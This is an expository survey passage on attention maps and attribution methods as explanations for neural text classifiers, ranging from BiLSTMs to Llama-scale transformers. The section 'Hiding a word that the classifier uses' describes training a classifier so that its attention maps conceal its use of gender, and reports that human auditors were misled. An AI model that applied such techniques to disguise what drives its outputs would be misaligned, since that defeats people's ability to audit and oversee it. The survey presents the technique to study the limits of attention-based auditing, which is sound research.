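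Wiegreffe and Pinter propose four tests. The simplest is to train the same BiLSTM with equal attention weights on all words. On the two news tasks this made almost no difference, with F1 falling from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They conclude that a task which doesn't need attention can't show whether attention explains anything, and they exclude both. The second task, telling hockey posts from baseball posts, had also produced Jain and Wallace's lowest correlation between attention and gradients, 0.08. In the remaining four classification tasks, the correlations run from 0.37 to 0.47, which is still modest but weaker evidence against attention as an explanation.

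Next, they trained eight BiLSTMs that differed only in their random starting values and compared their attention weights. The weights were surprisingly similar for short film-review sentences but varied widely for hospital summaries of patients without diabetes. If a search finds very different weights for those summaries, the difference is therefore little more than the normal variation between training runs.

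The third test reuses the BiLSTM's attention weights in a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this network too. The table gives F1 scores for the four remaining tasks.

| | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
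| Simpler network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simpler network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simpler network, BiLSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simpler network, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights helped the simpler network more than the weights it learned for itself. The last row uses weights from the fourth test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second BiLSTM, the adversary, to imitate the first one's outputs with different attention weights. For each text, training minimises

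$$\text{TVD}(p_a, p_b) - \lambda \sum_t \alpha^a_t \log\frac{\alpha^a_t}{\alpha^b_t}$$

where $a$ is the adversary, $b$ is the original network, and a larger $\lambda$ puts more pressure on the weights to differ. A single set of learned parameters now has to work for every text, which rules out adjusting the weights one review at a time.

Such adversaries exist. On long film reviews, one reached an average divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, while its outputs differed from the original's by only 0.022 on average and its F1 was 0.905. On short reviews, an adversary with a divergence of 0.624 imitated the original almost as well as one trained only to imitate it (0.036 against 0.032). On diabetes, performance suffered more, with F1 falling to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the earlier search considerably exaggerated how freely the weights can vary,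 but also that most of their own results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. The second conclusion is a substantial concession, because the adversary meets the standard they had set.

Their best counterargument is in the last row of the table. On long reviews, the adversary was as accurate as the original BiLSTM, but the simpler network reached an F1 of only 0.700 with the adversary's weights, compared with 0.863 with equal weights. The comparison on diabetes, 0.753 against 0.503, is harder to interpret because that adversary had already lost accuracy. Anaemia is an outlier, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to unbalanced data and to an adversary whose weights stayed closer to the original's.

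Ordinary training thus seems to put weight on words that help predict the label. This doesn't show that the BiLSTM's own output depended on those words, since the simpler network is a different classifier trained separately. The adversary, for example, labels long reviews correctly with weights that worsen the performance of a network without context, presumably because its hidden states at whichever positions get the weight contain evidence from the rest of the review.

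### Hiding a word that the classifier uses

The possibility of training an adversary matters most when the person who builds a classifier has a reason to mislead. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained classifiers to keep attention away from chosen words without giving up the information in them. They added a penalty to the usual training objective:

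$$-\lambda \log\left(1 - \sum_{t \in I} \alpha_t\right)$$

Here $I$ is the set of words to hide. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is zero if these words get no attention, about 0.7 if they get half of it, and 4.6 if they get 99%.

In one task, Pruthi and colleagues trained models to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. They removed nine tenths of the female surgeons and of the male physicians from the data, so that gender became a useful clue. A BiLSTM reached 93.3% accuracy when trained without the gender words. When trained with them, it reached 96.4% and placed 50.3% of its attention on those words. Adding a penalty for attention to the gender words left accuracy at 96.4% but cut their share of the attention to 0.08%, so an auditor looking at the attention map would see almost no sign of gender.

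In another task, the label was the gender of the pronouns in the biography. When Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention on the pronouns to zero, the penalised BiLSTM still labelled over 99% of the texts correctly, because the hidden states of neighbouring words also carried the gender information. A network without an LSTM can't move information between words in this way, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. Training had instead given the pronouns embeddings with very large norms, so even a tiny attention weight on them had a large effect.

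The penalty worked less well on film reviews with an unrelated Wikipedia sentence added, where penalizing attention to the review cut the BiLSTM's accuracy from 76.9% to 60.6%. BERT kept its accuracy of about 91% on the same task, even though Pruthi and colleagues had blocked attention between the review and the added sentence in every layer.

Three graduate students used attention maps for 50 biographies from each of three BiLSTMs to judge whether gender had influenced each prediction. They thought it had for 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and for none with the penalised version. They rated the penalised maps almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones, at 2.67 against 3.00 on a four-point scale. Maps from an adversary like Wiegreffe and Pinter's also hid gender, but were rated only 1.00 because they tended to put all the weight on one uninformative word. Three people are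 a very small sample, though they agreed almost perfectly.

These experiments show that a low attention weight is no evidence that a classifier ignores a word, at least when the auditor doesn't know how the developer trained the classifier. They don't show that attention weights are misleading about which words an honestly trained classifier uses.

### What the weights leave out

By 2024 the argument still rested mostly on experiments. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out mathematically how attention relates to two other kinds of explanation. Their classifier is not recurrent. It has one layer of the transformer's type of attention, with several heads, and the output layer follows directly. With a single head, its output is

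$$f = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(w \cdot v_t)$$

where $v_t$ is the value vector at position $t$ and $w$ comes from the output layer. The gradient of this output with respect to the embedding of word $t$ is

$$\alpha_t \left[ W_v^\top w + \frac{w \cdot (v_t - \bar{v})}{\sqrt{d}}\, W_k^\top q \right]$$

Here $\bar{v}$ is the weighted average of all the value vectors, $q$ is the query of the classification token, $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce values and keys. The first term in the bracket describes how a change to the word alters its value vector, and the second describes how the same change shifts the attention weights.

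The attention weight multiplies the whole expression, which helps explain why attention and gradients correlate at all. It also makes the high correlations in Jain and Wallace's simpler network less impressive. They computed gradients with the attention weights held fixed, which removes the second term in this formula and leaves $\alpha_t$ times a vector that is the same for every word. Their network was slightly more complicated than this formula assumes, but part of the agreement probably follows from the arithmetic in the same way.

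The other comparison is with LIME, a method that replaces random sets of words with a placeholder, runs the classifier on each version and fits a linear formula to the outputs. For long texts in which no word repeats, its score for the word at position $t$ is approximately

$$\frac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_t\, w \cdot v_t - \alpha^h_t\, w \cdot v^h_t\right)$$

where $h$ marks the values for a text made up of placeholders. Both LIME and the gradient therefore include the output layer, which an attention map omits. Suppose "dull" has a weight of 0.4 and $w \cdot v_t$ is −2. It lowers the output by 0.8, while the map shows only the 0.4. If $w \cdot v_t$ is 0, the word's value vector adds nothing to the output, but the map looks exactly the same.

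Lopardo and colleagues conclude that methods such as gradients and LIME give more useful insight than attention weights alone. In this classifier, the output is exactly the sum of each attention weight times $w \cdot v_t$, so a map of the weights alone is incomplete. Neely and colleagues argued in 2021 against using agreement between explanation methods as a test, because methods often disagree and disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong. That objection also applies to Jain and Wallace's correlations, but it has less force here because the formula itself shows what the map leaves out. Lopardo and colleagues acknowledge that the formulas don't cover networks with several layers.

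### What each side meant by an explanation

Jain and Wallace asked whether attention weights are faithful, meaning that they identify the words responsible for an output. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that the answer depends on the definition of explanation, and some writers they cite require only that an explanation be plausible. Under that definition, a second map does not count against the first, and only a study with human readers could show whether a map is good. The two sides ended up fairly close on faithfulness, since Wiegreffe and Pinter write that their own adversarial models should give pause to anyone who treats attention as the one true account of how inputs lead to outputs. The weaker definition is poorly suited to auditing because the maps that hid gender from three readers would count as good explanations.

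Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", and as a point of logic they are right. Several different edits to a text can also each change its label, and anyone can check that they do. An attention map supports a similar claim only if changing the weights would change the output, and for many texts it would not. The bigger problem is therefore that the output often depends so little on which map the network uses, not that other maps exist.

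Jain and Wallace go too far in the other direction when they write that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the negative label. The hidden state at "was" may contain information from "waste", in which case both maps would trace back to the same word. Neither map shows whether that happened. Finding out would require changing "waste" in the review itself and rerunning the whole classifier.

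## What do attention maps show in a transformer with many layers and heads?

The networks in the 2019 dispute had one attention weight per word, but the larger version of BERT has 24 layers of 16 heads and so produces 384 attention maps for a single text. Explaining a label with these maps requires working out what a large weight means in, for example, the eleventh layer.

### What the tools draw

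BertViz, an open-source program described in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019), draws these maps at three scales. The head view prints the text in two columns and connects the tokens with lines. A line from "it" on the left to "chicken" on the right means the position of "it" put weight on the position of "chicken", and a thicker line means more weight. The model view shows every head at once as a grid of thumbnails, with one row per layer. The neuron view shows the individual numbers in the query and key vectors, so a user can see which of them produced a given weight.

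Many heads have patterns that are easy to recognise. In one head of GPT-2, each word's attention goes to the word before it, while other heads link the items of a list or a pair of brackets. *AttentionViz* (2023) introduced a tool that plots queries and keys in a shared space to show trends across a model's heads.

Vig also used BertViz to look for gender bias in GPT-2. Given the prompt "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She", the model continued as if "She" were the nurse. Given "He" instead, it continued as if "He" were the doctor. In one head, "She" puts a large weight on "nurse", and "He" puts more on "doctor". The evidence of bias comes from the two continuations, which differ because one pronoun changed, as in a counterfactual edit. The attention map only suggests where in the network to look for the cause. It does not establish that this head works out whom the pronoun refers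 to, or that it does so by stereotype. Vig did not alter the head's weights to see whether the continuations would change, and lists such manipulation as future work.

### A position is no longer a word

An attention map labels each position with its input word, but from the second layer on, the vector at that position mixes information from several words. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) criticise maps that present a line in a later layer as a link between two words. They used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to each vector inside BERT. A position's own word usually remained the largest single contributor, but its share fell with every layer. A thick line to "film" in a late layer may therefore reflect attention to a vector that also contains information about "superb".

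Brunner and colleagues also prove that, in long texts, other attention weights could have produced the same output from a head. That output is a weighted sum of vectors that span at most 64 dimensions in the smaller BERT. If a text has 128 tokens, there are therefore at least 63 independent ways to shift a head's weights without changing its output, even though the weights must stay positive and sum to one. Jain and Wallace had to search for alternative weights that nearly preserved a recurrent network's output, whereas here exact alternatives must exist. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection still applies, because the proof does not show that a trained network would compute any of these alternatives.

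Brunner and colleagues subtract the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output and call the rest effective attention. Effective attention is identical to ordinary attention for texts shorter than 64 tokens, but the two diverge as texts get longer. In BERT's middle layers, ordinary attention maps show a peak at the separator, a token that BERT's input format places after each passage, but effective attention maps do not.

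### Tracing weights back to the words

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) try to estimate how much each input token contributes to a position in a later layer by tracing the attention weights back through the layers. They also account for the residual connection, which adds the attention output to the vector already at a position. This connection preserves a position's old content even when all its attention weight is on other positions, and a map of the attention weights does not show this.

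Their method, attention rollout, averages the weights over the heads of layer $l$ to get a matrix $W_l$, then gives half of the total to the residual connection:

$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R_l = A_l R_{l-1}, \qquad R_1 = A_1$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which represents each position keeping its own content. Row $i$ of $R_l$ gives each input token's estimated share of the content at position $i$ after $l$ layers.

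The table gives invented attention weights for a two-layer network and a text of three tokens: the classification token, "superb" and "film". Each weight is followed by its value in $A_l$. Each row is a position that the layer updates, and the columns are the positions it draws on. Only the classification token's row matters in layer 2, because the label depends on that position.

| | Classification token | "superb" | "film" |
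|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, classification token | 0.6 → 0.80 | 0.2 → 0.10 | 0.2 → 0.10 |
| Layer 1, "superb" | 0.2 → 0.10 | 0.6 → 0.80 | 0.2 → 0.10 |
| Layer 1, "film" | 0.1 → 0.05 | 0.8 → 0.40 | 0.1 → 0.55 |
| Layer 2, classification token | 0.2 → 0.60 | 0.2 → 0.10 | 0.6 → 0.30 |

Information from "superb" can reach the final vector through any of the three positions in layer 1. Rollout multiplies the values along each route and adds the results:

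$$0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.26$$

The same sum for "film" is $0.06 + 0.01 + 0.165 = 0.235$, and the remaining 0.505 goes to the classification token. A map of layer 2 would give "film" three times the weight of "superb", but rollout gives "superb" slightly more weight because it attributes an estimated 40% of the vector at the position of "film" to "superb" in layer 1.

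Attention flow, their other method, treats the same values as the capacities of pipes. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so "superb" gets $0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.5$, the same as "film". Abnar and Zuidema likewise found that flow spreads importance over a group of tokens without separating them sharply. In deeper networks the routes share pipes, so a program has to find the largest total they can carry together. The computation required grows with the fourth power of the text's length, compared with the square for rollout.

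They tested rollout and flow on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, as after "the key to the cabinets". They measured each token's importance by replacing it with an unknown-word token and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these scores was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. With gradients as the measure of importance, the differences were smaller (0.46, 0.54 and 0.61). For DistilBERT, a compressed BERT trained to classify film reviews, all three correlations with gradients were close to zero (0.09, 0.13 and 0.14), so the large improvement on the verb task is little evidence that rollout and flow help with sentiment classifiers.

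*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that this evaluation compared rollout and flow only with raw attention, and never used a benchmark that defines the relevant words independently of the model. Rollout also produces the same map for every label, because its formula doesn't include the output layer. In models that generate text, each position can use only itself and earlier tokens, so Abnar and Zuidema warn that both methods will favour the start of the text unless the user corrects for this.

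### The vector behind the weight

An attention weight multiplies a vector, and the length of that vector matters too. Write $u_j$ for the value vector at position $j$ after the head's output matrix has transformed it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, propose measuring the length of the product:

$$\|\alpha_{ij}\,u_j\| = \alpha_{ij}\,\|u_j\|$$

A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 1 produces a vector of length 0.6, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 5 produces one of length 1.0. An attention map would still shade the first three times as dark, because it shows only the weights.

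They applied this norm-based analysis to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. The separator received very large weights, but its vectors tended to be shorter where its weights were larger, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06. This explains an earlier result by Clark and colleagues, who found that changing the weights on the separator hardly affected BERT's predictions. BERT also discounts common words by giving them shorter vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between rarity and attention weight, so maps of the weights don't show this discount.

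The following year, the same group added the residual connection and the layer's normalisation step, which rescales each vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, split each updated vector into a part from the other positions and a part from the position itself. They then compared the lengths of the two parts:

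$$r_i = \frac{\|\text{part from other positions}\|}{\|\text{part from other positions}\| + \|\text{part from position } i\|}$$

In the smaller BERT, other positions supply 97.1% of the mixture if we count only attention weights. The figure falls to 48.6% under rollout's assumption that attention and the vector carried forward from the previous layer contribute equally, and to 18.8% when calculated from the actual vectors. Rollout therefore mixes words much faster than BERT does. A modest share in each of 12 layers can still add up, which is compatible with the mixing that Brunner and colleagues found. The calculation leaves out the small network that follows attention in every layer, so it covers only part of how a vector changes on its way to the output.

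### Attention sinks

BERT's separator is an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of the attention but carries little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 200 studies of sinks and stresses that a high weight alone is not enough to identify one. In models that generate text, the sink is usually the first token, and sometimes a delimiter or another word with little meaning. The review cites a finding that, in Llama and other widely used models, the first token often receives the highest weight in 98% of heads.

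A common explanation is that softmax forces the weights at each position to sum to one, so a head must assign weight even when the text contains nothing relevant to it. Putting that weight on a token with a short value vector keeps the head's output at that position close to zero.

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced how one such sink arises. They ran the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on 300 pieces of prose, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. They changed parts of the network and measured the average attention weight that tokens in the second half of each text put on the first position. That weight would be about 0.03 if each token spread its attention equally.

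| Change to the network | Weight on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| First token's embedding set to zero | 0.561 |
| First position's vector replaced with the second's | 0.017 |
| Query biases set to zero | 0.251 |
| Three key coordinates set to zero | 0.367 |
| Three random key coordinates set to zero | 0.563 |

GPT-2 adds a learned bias vector to every query. In the first layer, the small network after attention turns the position vector of the first token into a vector with three extremely large coordinates. Keys computed from this vector align closely with the query bias, so the dot product is large whichever word the query comes from.

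These heads put more than half their attention on the opening word, but the weight is almost the same when the network receives no information about what that word is. A high weight on an attention map therefore doesn't show that the output depends on the word. The experiment measured only attention weights, not how much the opening word affects the output. The mechanism is also specific to GPT-2. Other transformers that lack query biases, position vectors or the small networks still develop sinks, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that sinks must form in different ways in different models.

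### Contribution weights

Two long vectors can cancel each other out if they point in opposite directions, and a measure based on length misses this. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore add direction. Let $o_i$ be the attention output at position $i$, summed over all heads in the layer. The contribution of position $j$ through one head is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot (\alpha_{ij}\,u_j)}{\|o_i\|^2} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\|u_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\,\cos(o_i, u_j)$$

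Contributions sum to one over all heads and positions, and a negative contribution means that the token works against the output. For example, a single head might have vectors of only one number. The first token has a weight of 0.6 and a value of −0.5, "superb" has 0.3 and 4, and "film" has 0.1 and 1. The output is $-0.3 + 1.2 + 0.1 = 1$, so the contributions are −0.3, 1.2 and 0.1, and the token with the largest weight is the only one that lowers the output.

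The difference is also large in real models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token received 70.8% of the attention on average but accounted for only 14.2% of the contribution. (The paper gives the same figures for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, so one set may be a copying error.) Attention weights alone explained 5.5% of the variance in contributions, or 44.9% when the first token was excluded.

These figures show only that the two measures differ. To test which better identifies important tokens, Cunningham and Cirone ranked the tokens in each head, set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked ones to zero, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the text. If a ranking is good, removing the top tokens should harm prediction a lot and removing the bottom ones should harm it little. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On maths problems, contribution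 weights did better than raw attention for every model and at every removal rate, and attention multiplied by vector length fell between the two. Including direction brought the largest improvement. They report the results only as curves, so the margin is hard to quantify.

The main test protects sinks from removal, which affects the result. When Cunningham and Cirone allowed sinks to be removed, deleting the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse at once. By the rule of the test, this should count in favour of attention, because the models needed its top tokens. Cunningham and Cirone count it against attention because sinks carry no meaning. Yet in another experiment, shrinking the first token's value vector steadily worsened Llama's predictions, and they conclude that sinks actively suppress noise from many small weights. Contribution weights therefore seem better at finding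 tokens that carry content, but a token can matter to the model without carrying any.

The formula also describes only one layer's attention output and leaves out the residual connection. In a late layer, $u_j$ still comes from a mixture of tokens, so a large contribution from the position of "film" need not come from the word "film".

### The same attention in failures and successes

A pattern in an attention map can look like an explanation until someone checks how often it occurs in other cases. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) examines why a language model sometimes uses a word that the prompt has forbidden. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use the expected word. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when it was unlikely to give that answer without the instruction, and in 44% when it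 was very likely to.

A plausible explanation is that naming the word draws attention to it. The maps seem to support this, since in 90% of failures the model put more attention on the forbidden word than on "Do not". But it did the same in 93% of successes. Among the questions with the most likely answers, the average attention weights were nearly identical:

| Attention on | Failures | Successes |
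|---|---|---|
| The forbidden word in the instruction | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| "Do not" | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| The question | 0.211 | 0.213 |

The first version of the paper did not measure how often the signs it associated with failure also appeared in successful cases. Anyone who reads attention maps only for the outputs they want to explain makes the same mistake.

Failures and successes differed more clearly in what the last layers added to the forbidden word's logit. In the final layer, the small network raised it by 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention lowered it by 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Rana also replaced the vector at the answer position with the one from a run without the instruction. In the last layer of successful cases, this raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38, which shows that the late vectors carried the instruction's effect.

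The attention figures are averages over heads and layers, so a single head that behaves differently in failures could go unnoticed. They also cover only the position where the answer begins, although the model may have processed the instruction at earlier positions. The results come from one model with 7 billion parameters. Even so, an ordinary summary of the maps would not have distinguished the failures from the successes.

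### Where information can travel

Attention maps show which positions can pass information directly to which others. In a model that generates text, each position gives exactly zero weight to every later position, so it receives no information from them. If a weight is small but not zero, information can still pass, because a long vector can compensate for the small weight, as with the pronouns in Pruthi and colleagues' experiment. Information can also travel indirectly through other positions, as it did from "superb" in the rollout example.

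Maps are also a good source of hypotheses. Vig noticed a GPT-2 head whose attention weights decrease steadily with distance. The neuron view showed that its queries were nearly the same for every word, and that a few coordinates seemed to produce the decrease. Researchers could test this by changing those coordinates, which should change how far back the head attends, regardless of the text. They can also run deletion experiments on a language model to learn which heads' weights predict the results, instead of assuming that all heads are equally informative.

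GPT-2's attention map shows a bright column at the first word, called an attention sink. The map alone doesn't show whether the model needs the word itself or only its position, but changing each input separately helps distinguish the two. Zeroing the word's embedding left the column in place, while replacing the position vector removed it.

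## How do attribution methods give each word a score?

An attribution method scores each word by its effect on the network's output, whereas attention weights show how the network mixes its vectors. The output, written $f$ here, is usually the logit of one label or the difference between two logits. Attribution methods define "effect" differently, and two invented classifiers show how much the definition matters.

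Let $a$ be 1 if a review contains "superb" and 0 if it doesn't, and let $b$ be the same for "moving". An output of 1 means positive and 0 means negative. The first classifier needs only one of the words, and the second needs both:

$$f_{\text{OR}} = a + b - ab \qquad\qquad f_{\text{AND}} = ab$$

Both classifiers label "A superb and moving film" positive, and both label it negative when "superb" and "moving" are removed. An explanation of the positive label should differ between the two classifiers.

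### Gradients

The cheapest scores come from the gradient $g_i$ of the output with respect to the embedding $e_i$ of word $i$. It takes one run of the model and one backward pass. In the smaller BERT the gradient for each token is a list of 768 numbers, and a user has to reduce it to one. The two usual ways are

$$\|g_i\| \qquad \text{and} \qquad e_i \cdot g_i$$

The first, the gradient norm, measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in the word's embedding, in the direction that changes the output most. It is never negative, so it can't show whether a word counted for or against the label. The second, gradient times input, can be positive or negative. It estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the output keeps changing at its current rate.

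Lopardo and colleagues show the difference by computing seven explanations of a sentiment classifier's output on one text. All seven marked "questionable" as important, but only gradient times input and LIME showed it counting against a positive label. The two attention maps scored "popular" highest.

The assumption of a constant rate often fails. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, which rises steeply from 0 and then flattens. At $x = 1$ the output is 0.993 higher than at $x = 0$, yet the gradient there is only 0.034, so both gradient scores make the input look irrelevant. This effect, called saturation, can happen whenever a classifier is already very sure of its label. Gradients in deep networks can also change erratically between nearly identical inputs. SmoothGrad reduces this variation by averaging the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added,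 which requires one backward pass per copy.

For the OR classifier, the gradient with respect to $a$ is $1 - b$, which is 0 when "moving" is present. For AND, it is $b$, which is 1. By symmetry, "moving" gets the same scores, so both words score 0 for OR and 1 for AND. Multiplying by the input doesn't change these scores, because $a$ and $b$ are both 1.

### Leave-one-out

The leave-one-out score, which Sarpong and Commey treat as a form of occlusion, can be written with $x_{\setminus i}$ for the text without word $i$:

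$$f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

A text of $n$ words takes $n + 1$ runs of the model, so a 200-word review takes 201. The user has to decide whether to remove a word by deleting it, replacing it with a mask, or blocking all attention to its position.

With "superb" removed, the OR classifier still outputs 1 and the AND classifier outputs 0. Both words therefore score 0 under OR and 1 under AND, the same as with the gradient. The two methods agree only because each toy output is a straight line in $a$ when $b$ is fixed. In a real network they can differ a lot.

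Each leave-one-out score correctly measures the effect of removing one word alone, but the sum of the scores needn't equal the effect of removing the words together. Removing both words lowers the output of either classifier by 1, yet the scores sum to 0 for OR and 2 for AND. A reader who took the two zeros as shares of credit would conclude that neither word mattered to the OR classifier, although it labels the review positive only because of them.

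### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients to deal with saturation. The method starts from a baseline text with embeddings $e'$, moves all the embeddings together in a straight line to their real values, and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (e_i - e'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 g_i\big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\big)\, d\alpha$$

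The score is word $i$'s share of the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline. The shares always add up to the whole difference, a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

This follows from the chain rule. At each point on the path, the output's rate of change is a sum of one term per word, the gradient for that word's embedding times the embedding's rate of change. Adding up a word's terms along the path gives its score, so the scores add up to the total change in the output.

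For the toy classifiers, if the baseline contains neither word, then $a = b = \alpha$ along the path. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the gradient for "superb" falls from 1 to 0 in the OR classifier, where it equals $1 - \alpha$, and rises from 0 to 1 in the AND classifier, where it equals $\alpha$. Both gradients average one half, so each word gets a score of one half in both classifiers.

A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at $K$ points, usually between 20 and 300, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass. With a baseline of zero, using only the point at the end of the path gives gradient times input. For the saturated function above, that single point gives 0.034, while ten evenly spaced points (at 0.05, 0.15 and so on) give 0.983. The true value is 0.993. Completeness is therefore a useful check on $K$, because scores that sum to much less than $f(x)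 - f(x')$ mean that $K$ is too small.

Most points on the path are blends of real and baseline embeddings that correspond to no actual word. The network wasn't trained on such blends, so it may not behave sensibly there, and the check can't detect this. The scores also depend on the choice of a straight path, although their total is 1 on every path. If the path instead raises $a$ from 0 to 1 before raising $b$, "superb" gets 0 and "moving" gets 1 in the AND classifier. In the OR classifier, "superb" gets 1 and "moving" gets 0.

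### Shapley values

Shapley values avoid favouring one route from an empty text to the full one by averaging over every order in which the words can be added. For each order, a program adds the words one at a time and records how much the output changes with each. A word's Shapley value is its average change across all the orders.

In the OR classifier, the first word added raises the output by 1 and the second leaves it unchanged. In the AND classifier, only the second word raises the output, also by 1. Each word comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a score of one half in both classifiers, as with integrated gradients.

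For $n$ words, let $v(S)$ be the output when only the words in the set $S$ are present. Many orders share the same set of earlier words, and grouping them gives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Leave-one-out is a single term of this sum, the one in which every other word is already present.

The formula comes from game theory, where Shapley proposed it in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players. He proved that it is the only rule that meets four requirements. The shares must sum to the total. Two players who always contribute equally must get equal shares, and a player who never contributes must get nothing. If two games are added together, each player's shares must be added too. Most of the difficulty is in turning a text into a game, which these requirements don't cover.

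For a text of $n$ words, an exact calculation needs the model's output for all $2^n$ subsets of the words. That is 32 subsets for a five-word review and about a million for 20 words. Programs therefore sample word orders at random. The resulting estimate is correct on average, and its error shrinks as the sample grows.

The user also has to define $v(S)$, which Sarpong and Commey call the value function. The usual choice is to replace the words outside $S$ with something neutral. Another is to average the classifier's output over all the texts in a collection that contain the words in $S$. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a review contains "superb" and 0 otherwise, and one review in ten contains both "superb" and "moving" while the rest contain neither. For a review with both words, neutral replacement gives "superb" a score of 1 and "moving" a score of 0. Averaging gives each word 0.45,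 because every review that contains "moving" also contains "superb" and so gets an output of 1. The second result describes the collection correctly but gives credit to a word that the classifier ignores.

Researchers disagree about whether replacement or averaging is right. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues prefer replacement in almost every case, because averaging treats association as causation. Aas and colleagues prefer averaging for risk management, because replacement tests the model on combinations that never occur. Replacement seems the more sensible starting point for finding out which words a classifier uses, but for text it means running the classifier on sentences full of gaps.

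### LIME

LIME imitates the classifier near one text by fitting a weighted sum to its outputs on versions with random words removed:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \sum_{z} \pi(z)\Big(f(x_z) - \phi_0 - \sum_i \phi_i z_i\Big)^2$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present in a version and 0 if not, $x_z$ is that version of the text, and $\pi(z)$ is the version's weight in the fit. The score $\phi_i$ is the effect of word $i$ in the best-fitting formula. LIME usually adds a penalty that keeps the formula short. It requires one model run for each version, and the user chooses how many versions to sample.

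The two toy words allow four versions of the text. If all four count equally, the best fit gives each word one half in both classifiers. The constants $\phi_0$ differ, at $+\tfrac14$ for OR and $-\tfrac14$ for AND, but a highlighted text doesn't show them. The fit is also poor, off by one quarter on every version, because no weighted sum can represent either rule.

LIME normally gives more weight to versions that resemble the original. If the version without either word counts a third as much as the others, each word scores one third for OR and two thirds for AND. If that version doesn't count at all, LIME returns the leave-one-out scores. A user who changes the definition of "near" therefore moves between two different questions, even with the same program and classifier.

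One particular choice of weights produces Shapley values, and a program called KernelSHAP uses it. For a version that keeps $k$ of the $n$ words, with $k$ between 1 and $n-1$, the weight is

$$\pi = \frac{n - 1}{\binom{n}{k}\, k\,(n - k)}$$

KernelSHAP fits a linear model that must match the classifier's output exactly on the full text and on the empty text. In a five-word review, each version that keeps one or four words counts three times as much in the fit as each version that keeps two or three. KernelSHAP gives the exact Shapley values if it uses every version, and estimates if it uses a sample.

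### What half each leaves out

The table collects the scores for "superb" and "moving", with an empty baseline wherever the method needs one.

| | OR | AND | Cost for $n$ words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, gradient times input | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 run, 1 backward pass |
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | $n + 1$ runs |
| Integrated gradients | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | $K$ runs, $K$ backward passes |
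| LIME, equal weights | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | 1 run per sampled version |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | $2^n$ runs if exact |
| Smallest deletion that flips the label | both words | either word | depends on the search |

Integrated gradients, Shapley values and the equally weighted LIME give the two classifiers the same scores, and would give those scores to a third classifier that adds half a point for each word. The scores therefore don't show what would happen without "superb", because the output would stay at 1 for OR, fall to 0 for AND and fall to one half for the third classifier. The smallest deletion that flips the label does distinguish OR from AND, because OR requires removing two words and AND only one.

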